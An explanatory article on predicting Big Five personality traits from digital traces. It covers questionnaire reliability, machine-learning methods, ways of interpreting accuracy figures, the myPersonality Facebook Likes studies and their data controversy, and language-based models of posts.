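# Inferring Personality from Digital Traces: Social Media, Games, Music and Smartphones

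## Personality traits, digital traces and how accuracy is scored

Personality inference from digital traces means estimating someone's personality traits from the records they leave by using a device or an online service. A *digital trace* can be a Facebook Like, a post, a photograph, a game statistic, a play history or an entry in a phone's call log. Since about 2011, psychologists and computer scientists have trained statistical models on such records, and the best-known models use Facebook Likes. The inference is *passive* because the records exist for other purposes and the person answers no questions when scored. Almost every model, however, is trained to predict people's scores on a personality questionnaire they filled in about themselves.

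### The Big Five and the questionnaire

Most of this research uses the Big Five, which describes personality by five broad traits. In 1936 Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert collected almost 18,000 dictionary words that describe people, on the theory that any important difference between people will have a word for it. Later researchers looked for words that go together (people who call themselves friendly also tend to call themselves sociable) and found that five groups capture most of what the words describe. Noba's *Personality Traits*, a textbook chapter by Ed Diener and Richard Lucas, gives everyday examples of people at either end of each trait.

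| Trait | A high scorer | A low scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | enjoys seeing new haircuts and body piercings | has narrow interests and avoids unfamiliar moral systems |
| Conscientiousness | is never late for a date | prefers acting on the spur of the moment to planning |
| Extraversion | is the life of the party | prefers a quiet evening's reading to a loud party |
| Agreeableness | goes along with other people's political opinions | is quick to assert his or her own rights |
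| Neuroticism | worries constantly about little things | shrugs off small annoyances |

Many studies reverse neuroticism and report it as emotional stability. The examples describe extremes, but most people score somewhere in the middle. A person's score on one trait only weakly predicts their scores on the other four, so a profile needs five numbers.

Each trait divides into narrower ones, its *facets*. Someone who loves parties but dreads public speaking is high in sociability and low in assertiveness, both facets of extraversion, and a single extraversion score hides the difference. Psychologists don't agree on a list of facets. Christopher Soto and Oliver John list 15 in *The Next Big Five Inventory (BFI-2)*, while an older and widely used list has 30. The HEXACO model also adds a sixth trait, honesty-humility.

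A questionnaire turns answers into a score by adding them up. The Mini-IPIP, which the Noba chapter reprints, has 20 statements, four for each trait, each rated from 1 (very inaccurate) to 5 (very accurate). The extraversion items are "Am the life of the party", "Don't talk a lot", "Talk to a lot of different people at parties" and "Keep in the background". The second and fourth describe low extraversion, so the scorer subtracts those answers from 6. Someone who answers 4, 2, 3 and 2 gets 4 + 4 + 3 + 4 = 15, which counts as high. If the same person answers again two weeks later and moves the first and last answers one point towards the middle, the total falls to 13, which counts as neither high nor low.

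Psychologists call the consistency of a questionnaire's scores its *reliability*. Internal consistency is how well a scale's items agree with each other on a single occasion. Test-retest reliability is the correlation between the same people's scores on the same questionnaire at two different times. A meta-analysis of Big Five scales, *Measurement error in "big five factors" personality assessment* (2000), pooled 848 test-retest coefficients and 1,359 internal consistency coefficients. Average test-retest reliability ranged from 0.69 for agreeableness to 0.76 for extraversion, and average internal consistency ranged from 0.73 to 0.78.

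Retest correlations are higher for longer questionnaires and shorter gaps between tests. Henry, Thielmann and colleagues (2022), in *Test-retest reliability of the HEXACO-100*, had 416 people answer a 100-item questionnaire twice, about 13 days apart. The median retest correlation was 0.88 for the six broad traits, 0.81 for facets and 0.65 for single items. They chose a gap of two weeks because over months or years real change in personality mixes with error. The ten-item Big Five Inventory is much shorter, with two items per trait. In *Psychometric Evaluation of Chinese-Language 44-Item and 10-Item Big Five Personality Inventories*, retest correlations for a Chinese version after five to six weeks ranged from 0.52 to 0.87, depending on the trait and the sample. On Colby College's *The Big Five Inventory–2 (BFI-2)* page, the test's developers offer 30-item and 15-item forms but recommend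 the full 60 items for most studies. Researchers who want traces from thousands of volunteers have a strong motive to keep the questionnaire short, but this makes the trait scores they are trying to predict noisier.

In 1968 Walter Mischel argued that people behave far less consistently across situations than trait theory implies. For example, a child who cheats on a test may follow every rule of a game. The debate that followed ended in a compromise. Traits are poor predictors of what a person will do at a given moment but better predictors of how that person behaves on average over many occasions. This suits digital traces fairly well, since a month of phone logs or several years of posts covers many occasions.

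### From rooms and essays to phone logs

The idea that people leave signs of their personality predates the smartphone. In 1999, Pennebaker and King studied personality in writing with a program that counts words by category. According to P: The Online Newsletter for Personality Science, neurotic people used more negative emotion words and extraverted people more positive ones, though the effects were modest. In *A room with a cue* (2002), Gosling and colleagues had observers judge people from their offices or bedrooms alone, then compared these judgments with descriptions by the occupants and their peers. Different observers formed similar impressions from the same room, and the impressions were often accurate. Personality researchers call the unintended traces of people's behaviour *behavioural residue*, and Hinds and Joinson (2018), in *What demographic attributes do our digital footprints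 reveal?*, apply the term to browsing histories, language patterns and phone records.

After 2011, the records grew in scale and researchers began using models in place of human observers. The procedure is much the same for every source. Researchers recruit people who fill in a questionnaire and hand over their traces. They reduce the traces to *features*, single numbers such as calls per day, and fit a model that maps the features to the questionnaire score. Then they test the model on people whose data were not used to fit it. Pargent, Schoedel and Stachl (2023), in *Best Practices in Supervised Machine Learning*, work through a typical case with 624 volunteers, up to 30 days of smartphone records for each, and 1,821 features, such as the average number of calls at night. The model predicts each volunteer's score on the sociability facet of extraversion.

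The second step requires more judgment than it seems to. Montag, Duke and Markowetz (2016), in *Toward Psychoinformatics*, describe a researcher who wants to measure how much a phone interrupts its owner's day. The log records when the screen goes on and off. The researcher can count sessions, measure the time between them or add up the hours, and must decide whether playing music counts as use and how to treat times when someone lights up the screen without unlocking the phone. Each choice gives a different number from the same log. With so many numbers to try, some will correlate with a trait by chance, so Montag and colleagues call for independent replication.

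### Fitting a model without fooling oneself

The simplest model is linear regression. It predicts a score as a weighted sum of the features:

predicted score = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₚxₚ

Here the x's are one person's features and the b's are weights, the same for everybody. Fitting means finding the weights that minimize the squared errors on the sample. Any sample contains accidental patterns, and fitting the weights to those too is called *overfitting*. Yarkoni and Westfall (2017) measured its effect on R², the share of the variation in scores that a model accounts for. With 50 people and 20 predictors that are unrelated to one another, each with a true correlation of 0.1 with the outcome, the fitted model has an average R² of 0.45 on those 50 people. The true value in the population is 0.07, and the same fitted model has an R² of 0.02 on new people. With 200 people and five strong predictors,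 the gap is small (0.32 against 0.30). Trace data are much closer to the first case. The phone sample has almost three features per person, enough for an ordinary regression to reproduce every training score exactly and still be useless for anybody else.

*Regularised regression* deals with this by penalising large weights. The LASSO minimises the squared error plus λ times the sum of the weights' absolute sizes. The larger λ is, the more weights drop to exactly zero, so the method also selects a small set of features. When several features nearly duplicate one another, it tends to keep one more or less arbitrarily. The *elastic net* adds a second penalty, on the squared weights, which spreads the weight across such groups. This helps with digital traces, where calls per day, calls per week and minutes of calling all rise together.

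*Random forests* replace the weighted sum with decision trees, which are series of yes/no splits. *Introducing Machine Learning Models for Psychologists* (Ramos, 2025) gives the example of splitting people by whether their social anxiety score is over or under 10.5. Each split divides people into two groups that are more alike on the outcome, and further splits divide those groups again. The prediction for a new person is the average score of the group they end up in. A single tree overfits badly, so a forest grows hundreds and averages their predictions. Each tree uses a random draw of the sample and can choose from only a few random features at each split. Forests can pick up curved relationships and combinations of features that a weighted sum misses. However, as Pargent and colleagues note, they provide no simple equation showing how a feature affects the result.

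Neither method makes it safe to test a model on the people whose data trained it, so researchers usually use *cross-validation*. With ten folds, the researchers split the 624 phone users into ten groups of about 62, fit the model on nine groups and predict the scores of the tenth, then repeat until they have predicted the scores of every group. Each person's prediction therefore comes from a model fitted without that person's answers. The researchers must also choose the features and λ using only the nine training groups, because otherwise information about the test group leaks into the model. Yarkoni and Westfall describe a similar fault, *procedural overfitting*, in which analysts try several ways of cleaning or analysing the data and report the one that gave the best result.

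Pargent and colleagues explain that cross-validation assumes that new people come from the same population as the people the model was trained on, and that the relationship between features and trait has not changed since training. These assumptions may not hold for online services. A model that does well in cross-validation on student volunteers may do worse on the general public, or on students five years later who use the service differently.

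### What a correlation is worth

Researchers usually measure accuracy by the correlation, r, between predicted and self-reported scores among people left out of training. An r of 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one, while a negative r means that higher predictions tend to go with lower scores. The square of r is the share of variance that the predictions account for, so r = 0.40 means 16%. A correlation of that size reduces prediction error only slightly. If a trait scale has a standard deviation of 10 points, guessing the average for everyone gives errors with a standard deviation of 10, and predictions that correlate 0.40 with the scores reduce it to about 9.2.

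Some papers instead report R² on new people. This equals the square of r only when the predictions have the right average and the right spread. If a model ranks people fairly well but scores them all too high, r can still be fairly high, but the error reduces R². R² is negative when the model's predictions are worse than guessing the average for everyone.

Another way to read r is as a contest between two people. Pick two at random and let the model say which of them is the more extraverted. If predicted and self-report scores both follow a normal distribution (strictly, a joint one), then the difference between the two people's predictions and the difference between their actual scores also correlate at r. The model has the pair in the right order when both differences have the same sign, and the probability of that is

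1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

with the arcsine in radians.

| r | Variance accounted for | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% |
| 0.20 | 4% | 56% |
| 0.30 | 9% | 60% |
| 0.40 | 16% | 63% |
| 0.50 | 25% | 67% |
| 0.75 | 56% | 77% |

Guessing puts two people in the right order half the time, so a model at r = 0.40 orders 13 more pairs in every hundred correctly. That is a real signal across thousands of people but weak evidence for a decision about one person. Questionnaires are imperfect on this measure too. At a retest correlation of 0.75, typical of the older Big Five scales, a questionnaire puts two people in the same order on both occasions only 77% of the time.

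That imperfection is the reason for a common adjustment, the *correction for unreliability*. Treat a questionnaire score as a true score plus random error. Its reliability, rel, is then the share of the score's variance that belongs to the true part. Random error widens the spread of the scores without bringing them any closer to the predictions, so it shrinks the correlation by a factor of √rel. Dividing by the same factor undoes the shrinkage:

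corrected r = observed r / √rel

Correcting an observed r of 0.40 for a questionnaire reliability of 0.75 gives 0.40 / √0.75 = 0.46. Even a perfect prediction of the true trait would correlate only 0.87 (√0.75) with that questionnaire. Some researchers instead divide by √(rel₁ × rel₂), where rel₁ and rel₂ are the reliabilities of the questionnaire and the predictions, to correct for error in the predictions too.

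The corrected figure estimates the correlation that an error-free questionnaire would give. The correction does not improve the predictions themselves, and the model still had to train on noisy scores. *Bridging Traditional-Statistics and Machine-Learning Approaches in Psychology* lists measurement error, along with small samples, among four main difficulties in applying machine learning to psychological data. The result also depends on which reliability goes into the formula. For one HEXACO facet, unconventionality, Henry and colleagues found an internal consistency of 0.54 and a retest reliability of 0.78. An observed r of 0.30 on that facet would become 0.41 with the first and 0.34 with the second. Corrected and uncorrected correlations should therefore be listed in separate columns, and each corrected one should be reported with the reliability used.

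Percentages cause more confusion. Many studies, especially in computer science, split a trait into "high" and "low" and report how often the model picks the right class. Since most people sit near the middle of a trait, the cut separates people who are almost alike, and the percentage depends heavily on where it falls. With the same normal distributions as before, a model with r = 0.40 classifies 63% of people correctly if researchers cut both scores at the median. If they first drop the middle third of people, the same model reaches about 68%. Uneven classes also distort the percentage. If 65% of a sample counts as high, labeling everyone high is right 65% of the time.

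Hinds and Joinson found the same variety of measures when they reviewed 327 studies that predict attributes such as age and gender from digital traces. Some studies reported plain accuracy, while others reported F1 scores (a balance between false alarms and misses) or the area under the curve, which is the chance that a random member of one class gets a higher predicted score than a random member of the other. Reporting in psychology seems no more uniform. *Ensuring Transparency and Trust in Supervised-Machine-Learning Studies*, a reporting checklist for psychologists, describes a "troubling lack of consistency". Studies of gender often reach 80% accuracy, but they record gender as two categories to begin with. For extraversion, researchers create the two categories themselves by splitting the scores at a cut point, and readers can't convert the accuracy to r without knowing that cut point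 and the size of each class.

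## What Facebook Likes reveal: the myPersonality studies

A Facebook Like is a click that records approval of a photo, a friend's update or a page for a band, a brand or a book. Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, used Likes to predict personality, intelligence, politics and other attributes for 58,466 volunteers in the United States. The volunteers came from myPersonality, a Facebook application that let people take a personality questionnaire, see their scores and, if they chose, donate their profile data to research. Their average age was about 26, and 62% of them were women.

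### From a table of Likes to a trait score

The researchers began with a table with one row per user and one column for each of 55,814 Likes. A cell held 1 if the user had clicked that Like and 0 if not. About 10 million cells, or roughly 0.3% of the table, held a 1. The median user had 68 Likes, but some had several hundred, which raised the average to 170.

Personality scores were available for 54,373 users, which is fewer than the number of columns. A regression with one weight per Like would have overfitted badly. Kosinski and colleagues therefore shrank the table first, using *singular value decomposition* (SVD). SVD replaces thousands of overlapping columns with a small number of summary columns, called components. Each component is a weighted sum of a person's Likes. The method picks the weights that let a given number of components rebuild the original table with the smallest squared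 error. In symbols, it splits the table M into three parts:

M = U S Vᵀ

V holds each Like's weight on each component, S holds each component's size (its singular value), and U multiplied by S gives each user's position on each component. Dropping the components with small singular values leaves a much narrower table that keeps the main patterns.

An invented example with four users and five Likes shows the steps. The last column is each user's openness score on a four-item questionnaire scored from 4 to 20.

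| User | Salvador Dalí | Meditation | Pizza | Fishing | Motor racing | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| Ben | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Cal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| Dee | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 |

SVD gives these weights for the two largest components, C₁ and C₂:

| Component | Salvador Dalí | Meditation | Pizza | Fishing | Motor racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
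| C₁ | 0.425 | 0.425 | 0.526 | 0.425 | 0.425 |
| C₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

A user's position on a component is the sum of the weights of the pages that user likes. Ana gets 0.425 + 0.425 + 0.526 = 1.38 on C₁ and 0.5 + 0.5 + 0 = 1 on C₂. Ben gets 0.85 and 1, Cal 0.85 and −1, and Dee 1.38 and −1. C₁ mostly tracks how many pages someone likes. C₂ separates the Dalí and meditation pages from the fishing and racing pages, based only on which people liked which pages. The singular values are 2.29 for C₁ and 2 for C₂, and the two components account for 92% of the sum of squares in the table. Most of the remaining 8% concerns pizza, which Ana and Dee both like.

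Ordinary linear regression of the four openness scores on the two components then gives

predicted openness = 13 + 0 × C₁ + 3 × C₂

The number of pages someone likes does not matter here, so C₁ gets no weight. A fifth person, Eve, likes Dalí and pizza but has never taken the questionnaire. Her position on C₂ is 0.5, so her predicted score is 13 + 1.5 = 14.5. She would get the same prediction if she liked meditation instead of Dalí. Pooling pages in this way is the main benefit of SVD with real Likes, because most pages have too few fans for a regression to learn a separate weight for each.

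Kosinski and colleagues kept 100 components, so each volunteer's row shrank from 55,814 numbers to 100. For a few attributes with smaller samples, such as drug use, they kept 30. They then fitted a linear regression for scores such as openness or age, and a logistic regression, which predicts the probability of belonging to a class, for two-way attributes such as gender. They tested both with 10-fold cross-validation. Their diagram shows the SVD running on all users before cross-validation, so the Likes of the people held out for testing probably helped shape the components. The SVD did not use those people's questionnaire scores, so any leakage is mild.

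### How accurate the predictions were

Openness was the most predictable of the Big Five, with a correlation of 0.43 between predicted and self-report scores. Extraversion followed at 0.40. The other three traits were at about 0.3, and Montag and colleagues give 0.29 as the lowest. Intelligence, measured in 1,350 volunteers with a test of visual puzzles, reached 0.39. Satisfaction with life reached only 0.17, and Kosinski and colleagues suggest that its questionnaire picks up passing moods while Likes build up over years. Age, at 0.75, was far easier to predict than any psychological trait.

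A correlation of 0.43 means that the model would pick the more open of two random volunteers about 64% of the time, assuming normal distributions. With a correlation of 0.30, it would be right about 60% of the time.

The study became famous for larger numbers than these. According to its abstract, the model "correctly discriminates" between gay and heterosexual men in 88% of cases and between Democrats and Republicans in 85%. These figures are areas under the curve, so they do not mean that the model classifies 88% of men correctly. Only 4.3% of the men in the sample were classed as gay, based on the "Interested in" field of their profiles. If the model's scores are normally distributed with the same spread in both groups, a cut-off that catches 80% of the gay men will also flag 20% of the heterosexual men. Out of 1,000 men it would flag about 228, of whom only 34 would be gay.

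The researchers also measured how accuracy depends on the number of Likes. They ran the model on random subsets of 1 to 300 Likes from 500 users who each had at least 300. Even a single random Like gave better than chance accuracy, and each additional Like added less than the one before. The 0.43 for openness therefore combines more and less accurate predictions, because the sample included people with one Like and people with 700.

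Liking "Thunderstorms", "Science", "The Colbert Report" or "Curly Fries" was among the strongest predictors of high intelligence, and liking "Sephora" or "Harley Davidson" was among the strongest predictors of low intelligence. Kosinski and colleagues see no obvious connection between curly fries and intelligence, but a Like can predict a trait without one. A page's weight depends on who happened to like it at the time, and those people may have found it through friends who resemble them. Chance probably also plays a part, because a search through tens of thousands of Likes for the strongest predictors, using 1,350 test-takers, will find some that stand out by luck. Cross-validation protects the overall correlation of 0.39 against this, but it offers less protection to a list of the most striking pages. Pages with an obvious link to a trait contributed little to the predictions. Fewer than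 5% of the users labelled gay had liked an explicitly gay page, so the model had to rely on weaker signals from more popular pages, such as "Britney Spears".

### "As informative as the test"

Kosinski and colleagues compared each correlation with the questionnaire's test-retest reliability. For openness, the correlation was 0.43 and the reliability was 0.50, so they concluded that Likes are "roughly as informative" about openness as the person's own test score. For the other traits, the correlations were about half the reliability.

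The openness result reflects the questionnaire as much as it does Likes. The questionnaire had 20 items, four per trait, and its retest correlation of 0.50 is low compared with the usual 0.7 or so for Big Five scales. At 0.50, it puts two people in the same order on both occasions only 67% of the time. Real change in people between the two sittings would also lower the correlation, so measurement error may not explain the whole gap.

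If the change in people's openness scores between the two tests is all random error, correcting 0.43 for a reliability of 0.50 gives 0.43 / √0.50 = 0.61, the correlation that Likes would have with an error-free openness score. If a better questionnaire with a reliability of 0.75 replaced the 20-item form, the correlation between the predictions and the new scores would rise to 0.61 × √0.75 = 0.53, but the retest correlation would rise to 0.75. Likes would then look clearly worse than the test. So the claim holds only for guessing how someone will answer four openness items on another day, where an earlier set of answers is just slightly better than a list of Likes. It does not follow that Likes can replace a good personality questionnaire.

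### The comparison with friends, family and spouses

Two years later, Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell (2015) made a bolder claim in *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans*. They used a much better questionnaire, with 100 items, answered by 86,220 volunteers who also came from myPersonality. Predictions from Likes correlated 0.56 with the volunteers' self-report scores, while ratings by their Facebook friends correlated 0.49.

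Volunteers could also use the app to invite people listed as friends or family on Facebook to rate their personality. Of the volunteers, 17,622 had one such judge and 14,410 had two. According to the University of Cambridge's press release on the study, the model needed 10 Likes to be more accurate than a work colleague, 70 for a friend or housemate, 150 for a parent or sibling and 300 for a spouse. The average Facebook user had about 227.

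The thresholds for colleagues, family members and spouses are based on indirect comparisons. Their benchmarks came from an earlier meta-analysis of studies in which people rated someone they knew, so this study did not test the model and spouses on the same volunteers. Each threshold is the number of Likes at which the model's accuracy reaches an average taken from other samples and questionnaires. The mean number of Likes also makes the model look more accurate than it would be for a typical user. In the 2013 sample the mean was 170, but half the users had 68 or fewer, which would put them below the threshold for beating a friend.

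The comparison also put the friends at a disadvantage. They filled in a ten-item form, with two items per trait, while the volunteers rated themselves on 100 items. Two items gave the friends little room to express what they knew about a trait. Researchers also judged accuracy by agreement with the volunteers' self-ratings, and they had trained the model on thousands of self-reports to predict such ratings. The friends had no such training and were answering a slightly different question, about what the person is like to others. If a man thought he was calm, a friend who called him anxious would be counted as wrong, even if everyone else who knew him agreed with the friend.

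A psychologist who reviewed the paper for the journal made a related point in Hogan Assessments' *Does a Computer Know Your Personality Better Than Your Friends?* (Hogan sells personality tests, so it has a commercial interest in the answer). People click Like to express themselves, so a link between Likes and self-ratings is a link between two kinds of self-description. The reviewer thinks that Likes are only weakly related to a person's reputation.

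The same reviewer considers the gap between 0.56 and 0.49 real but small, and estimates that the model would correctly guess whether someone is above average on a trait 78% of the time, compared with 74.5% for a friend. These percentages come from the shortcut (1 + r)/2, which overstates accuracy for normally distributed traits. The arcsine formula gives 69% for the model and 66% for the friend, a difference of about three people in every hundred.

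### Raw or corrected?

The model may have no advantage, depending partly on whether the researchers corrected these correlations for unreliability and in which direction. The abstract and the press release give 0.56 and 0.49 without mentioning a correction. Two calculations suggest that the figures may not be plain correlations from a single sample.

The size of the jump from 2013 is one reason for suspicion. The average correlation for the Big Five in the earlier study was about 0.34. A longer questionnaire contains less noise, which raises the correlation, but only up to a limit. For this alone to raise it from 0.34 to 0.56, the 20-item form would need to have had a reliability of about 0.37, lower than even its retest figure for openness. Something else must have contributed, perhaps a better model, more Likes per person, a correction, or several of these.

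The other reason comes from figures that Hogan Assessments' reviewer cites to show that friends and Likes capture different things. After controlling for the model's predictions, friends' ratings still correlated 0.42 with self-reports. After controlling for the friends' ratings, the model's predictions still correlated 0.38. From these numbers one can work out how much of the variance in self-reports the two sources explain together, and there are two ways to do it:

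- starting with friends: 0.49² + 0.38² × (1 − 0.49²) = 0.35
- starting with the model: 0.56² + 0.42² × (1 − 0.56²) = 0.43

The two answers must be equal for one trait in one sample. Averaging over five traits can make them differ somewhat, but a gap this wide suggests that the numbers come from different samples or that only some of them had a correction applied. The reviewer may also have swapped the two figures, but undoing the swap would only narrow the gap, to 0.37 versus 0.41.

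The ranking could depend on whether 0.49 is a raw correlation or already corrected for the unreliability of the friends' ten-item form. If it is raw, the short form explains part of the friends' lower score. Correcting for this means dividing 0.49 by the square root of the form's reliability, which gives more than 0.56 if the reliability is below 0.77, as it easily could be with two items per trait. In that case, an average friend using a longer form might match or beat the model. If 0.49 is already corrected, the model's small lead stands.

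Youyou and colleagues also found that computer models agreed with one another more than human judges did. This shows that the method is consistent, but consistent predictions can share the same errors. The models' predictions were also better than human ratings at predicting outcomes such as substance use, political attitudes and physical health, and for some outcomes they were better than the volunteers' self-ratings. This is stronger evidence because the outcomes don't depend on the personality questionnaire. However, the 2013 study had already shown that Likes predict drinking, smoking, drug use and party affiliation directly. A trait score built from Likes may include that information, and so predict politics well without being a better measure of, say, openness.

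The evidence supports a more modest claim than the 2015 paper's title. Given enough Likes, a model can predict how people will describe themselves about as well as a friend who answers ten questions about them, and combining the two improves the prediction. A later pooled comparison of human and computer judges suggests the opposite of the 2015 result.

### The end of myPersonality

Both studies, like many other papers, drew on a single pool of volunteers. David Stillwell created the myPersonality app in 2007, shortly before starting his doctorate, and planned to share it with his 50 Facebook friends. Stillwell and Kosinski (2015), in *myPersonality Project website*, report that six million people took one of its questionnaires before the pair closed the app in 2012 for lack of time, and that about 40% opted in to donate their Facebook data. *Inferring Human Traits From Facebook Statuses*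 (2018) instead gives over 7 million quiz-takers and over 3 million who shared their profiles, while Facebook later put the number who shared at about 4 million.

Stillwell and Kosinski shared anonymised data with other academics, and together they published more than 100 papers on it. According to *Inferred vs traditional personality assessment* (2021), it is the largest dataset in personality prediction research. Sharing it gave many researchers a sample they could not have recruited themselves. But agreement between these papers is weaker evidence than it looks, because anything unusual about the people who took a Facebook quiz between 2007 and 2012 would show up in all of them.

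Stillwell and Kosinski say they stopped sharing the data in April 2018 because vetting projects and complying with regulations had become too much work for two people. Facebook suspended the app on 7 April. In May, New Scientist reported that a poorly secured website had left the data open to outsiders for four years (cited in Price, 2018, *Huge New Facebook Data Leak Exposed Intimate Details Of 3 Million Users*). Stillwell and Kosinski say that an academic had put login details in a file for students on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, and that they closed the account when they found out.

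Facebook banned the app outright that August. Archibong (2018), in *An Update on Our App Investigation*, wrote for the company that myPersonality had refused an audit and had shared information with researchers and companies "with only limited protections in place". Facebook said it would notify the roughly 4 million people affected. Stillwell would not tell Fortune (2018) whether he had declined an audit. In a statement quoted in KQED's *Developer of myPersonality App Fires Back Against Facebook's Allegations*, he called it odd that Facebook claimed not to have known about the research, since it had certified the app in 2009 and paid for him to attend a workshop on using its data in 2011. Stillwell and Kosinski say they never shared data for a commercial purpose, but New Scientist found that company researchers could get access if they did not directly earn money from it. Stillwell and Kosinski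 also say that Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy whose scandal had prompted Facebook's audits, had no access to the data.

The main scientific loss is that outsiders can no longer check the results. Kosinski and colleagues had deposited the data for the 2013 paper in the myPersonality database, so new researchers lost access to both at once. The organisers of a workshop on personality recognition released a sample of 250 users, but it contains status updates and friendship networks, not Likes, so it can't be used to check these results.

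### Likes after 2013

Collecting a new sample has also become harder. In 2013 Likes were public by default. Stillwell and Kosinski say that Facebook made them private by default soon after the paper came out. Apps could still ask users for permission to read them, but Facebook began reviewing these requests in 2014, and *An Update on Our Plans to Restrict Data Access on Facebook* (Schroepfer, 2018) announced stricter requirements for any app requesting access to Likes, posts or photos. As of April 2026, the developer documentation of Meta, Facebook's parent company, still lists a permission, subject to review, to read the pages a user has liked. The permission can be used to personalise an app, as dating and music apps do, or to let parents monitor children under 18, but not for academic research.

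Some researchers did collect new Likes before or during these changes. Marengo and Settanni (2024), in *Examining the Postdictive Validity of Self-Report Big Five Personality Traits*, recruited Italian Facebook users between March and June 2018 through an app that had passed Facebook's review. Of the 2,349 people who provided both a questionnaire and their Likes, they analysed the 601 who had at least ten years of activity. Together, these users had liked 434,252 different pages. The researchers replaced each page with its Facebook category, such as "Musician/band", and reduced the categories to 20 interests using a topic model, which groups categories that tend to occur together. They then correlated each interest with each trait separately for each of the ten years and averaged the results.

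The average correlations were small. People high in openness liked more pages about art, theatre and music, with correlations of 0.10 to 0.11. Extraverts liked more pages for nightclubs (0.12) and restaurants (0.10). Conscientious people liked fewer pages of nearly every kind, and the strongest correlation in the study was −0.15, between conscientiousness and pages for musicians and entertainers. Agreeableness and emotional stability had no average correlation as large as 0.10 with any interest. The correlations were mostly steady over the ten years, which suggests that traits have a lasting influence on what people like.

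These numbers can't be compared directly with the 0.43 and 0.40 from 2013, because Marengo and Settanni did not train a model to predict personality scores. A model can combine small correlations into a larger one. The four interests linked to openness would together reach a correlation of about 0.20 if they were unrelated to one another, but they probably overlap, since open people clicked Like more often overall. The Italian questionnaire also had only two items per trait, and page categories discard much of the detail that SVD on individual pages can use. The study supports the direction of the earlier findings in a new country, with openness and extraversion again linked to people's interests, but it doesn't show how accurate a model trained on such data would be. A direct repeat would need a few thousand people who complete a long questionnaire and share their full lists of liked pages,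 and a cross-validated model like the one from 2013.

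## Words in Facebook, Twitter and Reddit posts: models trained on language

Researchers can use Likes directly as features, because a person either clicked on a page or did not, but with posts they first have to decide what to count. Some count words in categories that psychologists defined in advance. Others identify the words, phrases and topics to use by analyzing a large collection of posts.

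### Turning a post into numbers

The standard tool for counting words by category is Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), which Pennebaker and King used in their 1999 study. Human judges sorted common words into categories such as articles, family, anger and the body, and the 2007 version has 64 categories. The program reports the percentage of a person's words that fall in each one. Researchers call this a *closed-vocabulary* method because it doesn't categorize words outside its dictionary.

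Schwartz, Eichstaedt and colleagues (2013), in *Personality, Gender, and Age in the Language of Social Media*, introduced an *open-vocabulary* alternative. Their software splits posts into words, emoticons and punctuation, adds two- and three-word phrases, and groups words into topics. An invented post shows the difference:

"I hate the computer at work so sick of it :( party with my friend tonight and I love a party"

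The post has 20 words, or 21 units counting the emoticon. The first four rows of the table use a shortened LIWC-style dictionary, and the remaining rows use the open vocabulary.

| Method | Feature | Count | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | First-person singular (I, me, my) | 3 of 20 | 15% |
| Closed | Articles (a, an, the) | 2 of 20 | 10% |
| Closed | Negative emotion (hate, cried, nervous) | 1 of 20 | 5% |
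| Closed | Social words (friend, talk, mate) | 1 of 20 | 5% |
| Open | "party" | 2 of 21 | 9.5% |
| Open | "computer" | 1 of 21 | 4.8% |
| Open | ":(" | 1 of 21 | 4.8% |
| Open | "sick of" | 1 of 21 | 4.8% |
| Open | A topic about going out | weighted sum | 3.4% |

The software keeps a phrase only if its words occur together much more often than chance predicts. If "of" makes up 2% of all words but follows "sick" half the time, "sick of" is 25 times as common as expected by chance. The software scores each phrase by the logarithm of this ratio and drops those below a threshold.

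Topics come from *latent Dirichlet allocation*, a method that finds clusters of words that tend to appear in the same messages. It uses no personality data. A person's use of a topic is

p(topic, person) = Σ p(topic | word) × p(word | person)

where the sum runs over all the person's words. If the going-out topic has a probability of 0.3 given "party", 0.1 given "tonight" and 0.02 given "friend", the post scores (2 × 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.02) / 21 = 0.034.

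Schwartz and colleagues found that extraverts wrote "party" more often and introverts wrote "computer" more often, while neurotic people favoured the phrase "sick of" and not just the word "sick". LIWC has social categories but none for parties, so it would miss some of these differences. It also puts a word in the same category in every setting, although "crude" may be negative in a student essay and is neutral in an oil company's report.

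### The small studies of 2011

The first attempts to predict traits from social media had a few hundred participants at most. Golbeck, Robles and Turner (2011), in *Predicting Personality with Social Media*, predicted the traits of 167 Facebook users from LIWC categories and profile details. The 64 LIWC categories alone leave fewer than three people per feature, which raises the risk of overfitting. The predictions were better than chance for people held out of training, though Schwartz and colleagues describe the success as limited. Golbeck's group also studied 279 Twitter users, adding features such as hashtags and links.

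In the same year, Quercia, Kosinski and colleagues used profile counts instead of words in *Our Twitter Profiles, Our Selves*. For 335 myPersonality users who had linked their Twitter accounts, they recorded how many accounts each person followed, how many followers they had and how many reading lists included them. Twitter shows these counts even when a user hides their tweets. The correlations with traits were weak. People with more followers were somewhat more extraverted (0.15) and less neurotic (−0.19), and people on more reading lists were more open (0.17).

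Quercia and colleagues nevertheless reported that the three counts predict personality accurately. The root-mean-square error, which measures the typical size of a prediction error, ranged from 0.69 for openness to 0.88 for extraversion on a scale from 1 to 5. They compared this with the winning entry in a Netflix competition to predict film ratings, which had an error of 0.86. A more useful comparison is with guessing the average score for everyone. A predictor that correlates 0.15 with a trait has an error about 1% smaller than that guess. Even if the three counts together correlated 0.30 with extraversion, guessing the average would have given an error of about 0.92, against 0.88 for the model. Openness may have had the smallest error simply because people's openness scores varied less.

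### What 75,000 people add

Schwartz and colleagues studied about 75,000 myPersonality volunteers, each with at least 1,000 words of status updates. They dropped words and phrases used by fewer than 1% of people, which left 24,530, along with 2,000 topics.

They also tested how many people the open-vocabulary method needs. Using gender as a simple example, they counted the words and phrases that differed significantly between men and women in random subsamples. They found none with 50 people, 7 with 500, 1,489 with 5,000 and 13,152 with 50,000. Personality is more weakly related to language than gender is, so it should need even larger samples. Tal Yarkoni, in an earlier study of 406 bloggers, found 13 words significantly related to conscientiousness, while Schwartz and colleagues found thousands.

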